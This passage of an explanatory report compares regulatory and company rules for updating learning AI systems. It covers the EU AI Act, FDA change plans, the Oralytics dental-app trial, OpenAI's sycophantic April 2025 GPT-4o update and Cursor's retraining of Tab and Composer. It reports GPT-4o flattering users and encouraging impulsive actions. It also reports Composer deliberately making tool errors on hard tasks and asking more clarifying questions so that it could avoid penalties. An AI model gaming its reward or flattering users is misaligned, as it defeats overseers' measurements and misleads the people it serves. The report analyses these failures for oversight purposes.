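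Unlike FDA's guidance, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act doesn't call for planned changes to maintain or improve performance. If a hiring system is accurate 80% of the time and its provider's documentation allows updates to lower this to 75%, such an update wouldn't need a new assessment under this provision. The provider must still meet Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A large drop might breach that article, but the Act sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a comparison with the previous version or with human recruiters. AI in medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device rules.

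These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, takes an approach closer to that of the US. In 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for change plans: a plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent and cover the product's whole life. The principles aren't binding and don't set a permitted loss. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, UK and US officials were still discussing how to adapt their rules to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

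### Oralytics: an algorithm that learned during a health trial

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better. In a trial that ran from fall 2023 to summer 2024, its algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) describes how the designers used earlier data, expert advice and simulations to prepare the algorithm for the trial.

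The algorithm's reward was a measure of brushing quality, minus a penalty for sending prompts too often. Without the penalty, it might have learned to send prompts that helped at first but that people would soon ignore. Before the trial, the team tested the software on its own staff and then on nine participants for 35 days.

As one safeguard, the probability of sending a prompt always stayed between 20% and 80%, which limited how far the algorithm could act on what it had learned. The designers chose these limits so that they would have enough data on both options to answer scientific questions later. The limits also meant that the algorithm never stopped exploring. If prompts had made someone's brushing worse, that person would still have received about 28 of them on average over the 140 decisions. The same design would be unacceptable for doses of a blood thinner. A baseline constraint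 would instead have restricted the less reliable option.

The fallbacks handled software failures. Each morning the algorithm prepared a backup schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's 70 days. It crashed twice, and participants' phones then used the latest schedule they had saved. Three other times it lost contact with its database and gave the affected participants schedules that weren't personalized. When a participant's data were missing or malformed, the team stored the affected records but didn't let the algorithm learn from them.

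This kind of protection matters because a proof about a learning algorithm, including a guarantee that it will do no worse than the baseline, assumes that the software around it works. In MiWaves, a similar trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among young adults, the team removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without passing the change to the algorithm. The algorithm then assigned some people the prompts it had chosen for others. The developers fixed the fault within a day.

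Nobody yet knows whether Oralytics improves brushing compared with no coaching. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* uses data from the first trial to evaluate the algorithm's design, and announces a randomized trial as the next phase. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists 230 participants and gives the trial's dates as January 2026 to September 2027. Everyone gets an electric toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group gets coaching from Oralytics. The trial can show whether the coaching helps, but not whether an algorithm that learns is better than a fixed schedule of prompts, because no group receives prompts on a fixed schedule.

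In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli (2026) found that prompts worked better when their timing adapted than when they came at fixed times based on what users had told the app. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report a large randomized trial in which personalized exercise prompts from a learning algorithm outperformed fixed rules, although keeping people engaged over the long term was still difficult. These results are encouraging for online learning, but they are averages at the end of a study, so they don't show that the algorithms stayed above their baselines while they were learning.

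### GPT-4o: an update that users seemed to prefer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

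OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to support their impression. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

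The training helps explain why users' reactions were a poor check. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and A/B tests that measure how much people like a model can have the same bias.

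A rule that user approval must not fall below its baseline would therefore have accepted the update. Checking approval separately for each group of users wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Blood tests can reveal that a new dosing rule harms patients with kidney disease. But users who get enthusiastic support for a reckless plan may rate that answer higher than a sensible warning, in which case the group that is harmed has the best scores.

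OpenAI reduced the damage quickly because it still had the old version. It first changed the model's system prompt to make it less sycophantic, then restored the previous model over about a day. The company also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. This would have made a difference in April, when the testers' doubts were the only direct warning. But the commitment relies on judgement and sets no limit on how much worse a new model may be than its predecessor.

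### Cursor: several updates a day

Cursor's developers retrain Tab, its code-completion feature, on what programmers do with its suggestions, which is a more demanding test than whether they like an answer. In a simplified version of the reward the developers have described, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be at least 25%.

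In 2025 Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Given the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion, the new model would therefore produce about 1% more accepted suggestions and far fewer unwanted ones. This average improvement doesn't show how the many versions released along the way performed.

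According to the company's 2026 account of Composer, the team runs a set of coding tests on the new version in each five-hour cycle to check for regressions. In A/B tests of the method, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. The team had discarded examples in which the model used a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. The team fixed this by counting the errors as failures. Later, Composer started asking more clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

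These faults appeared in how the model behaved towards users, and a test of whether its finished code works could easily miss them. A model that avoids hard tasks may even look better if developers count only the edits it makes. Cursor's monitoring after release was therefore as important as its check before release.

With frequent updates, declines too small for the check to detect can also add up. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If each one lowered Composer's success rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, no test would detect the difference between one version and the next, but the model would lose more than 17 points in a year. A fixed set of coding tests can reveal such a decline if the team compares the latest scores with those from months earlier. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so this may be a reasonable risk for Cursor, but the same evidence would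 not be enough for a medical device.

### Which of these rules set a floor?

A rule works as a baseline constraint only if it names a comparator, limits how much worse than that comparator a system may perform, and sets a consequence for exceeding the limit.

| Rule or practice | Comparator | Limit on the loss | What happens if the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Original and last version | Set by the company and reviewed by FDA | The company may not release the update under the plan |
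| EU Article 43(4) | None | None, but the system must still meet the Act's requirements | Changes outside the documentation may need a new assessment |
| EU Article 15(4) | None | None | The provider must reduce harmful feedback loops |
| Oralytics | None for participants' results | None | Backup schedules apply when the software fails |
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | Previous version | None announced | OpenAI decides whether to release |
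| Cursor's Composer | Earlier performance on coding tests | No significant regression | The team holds the update back |

Only the FDA plan can create a baseline constraint with legal force, and only if the company writes a comparison with earlier versions into its acceptance criteria. Article 43(4) is mainly a documentation rule, backed by general standards that don't depend on how well the system performed before. Article 15(4) requires action, but only on one way that learning can go wrong, and it doesn't limit the loss. Cursor voluntarily applies a baseline constraint, but a weak one, because an update can pass when the tests are too small to detect harm.

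Even the FDA plan covers only updates, not exploration. It can stop a company from releasing a worse version, but it doesn't limit how many patients may do badly while a device tries new options. None of these rules includes a budget, a tolerance on the running total or a floor under every decision. Companies could propose one in response to FDA's request for guardrails on automatic updates. For example, the maker of the dosing tool could promise to keep expected successes above 57 per 100 patients at all times, and FDA would then have to judge whether the company's baseline, data and assumptions supported that promise.
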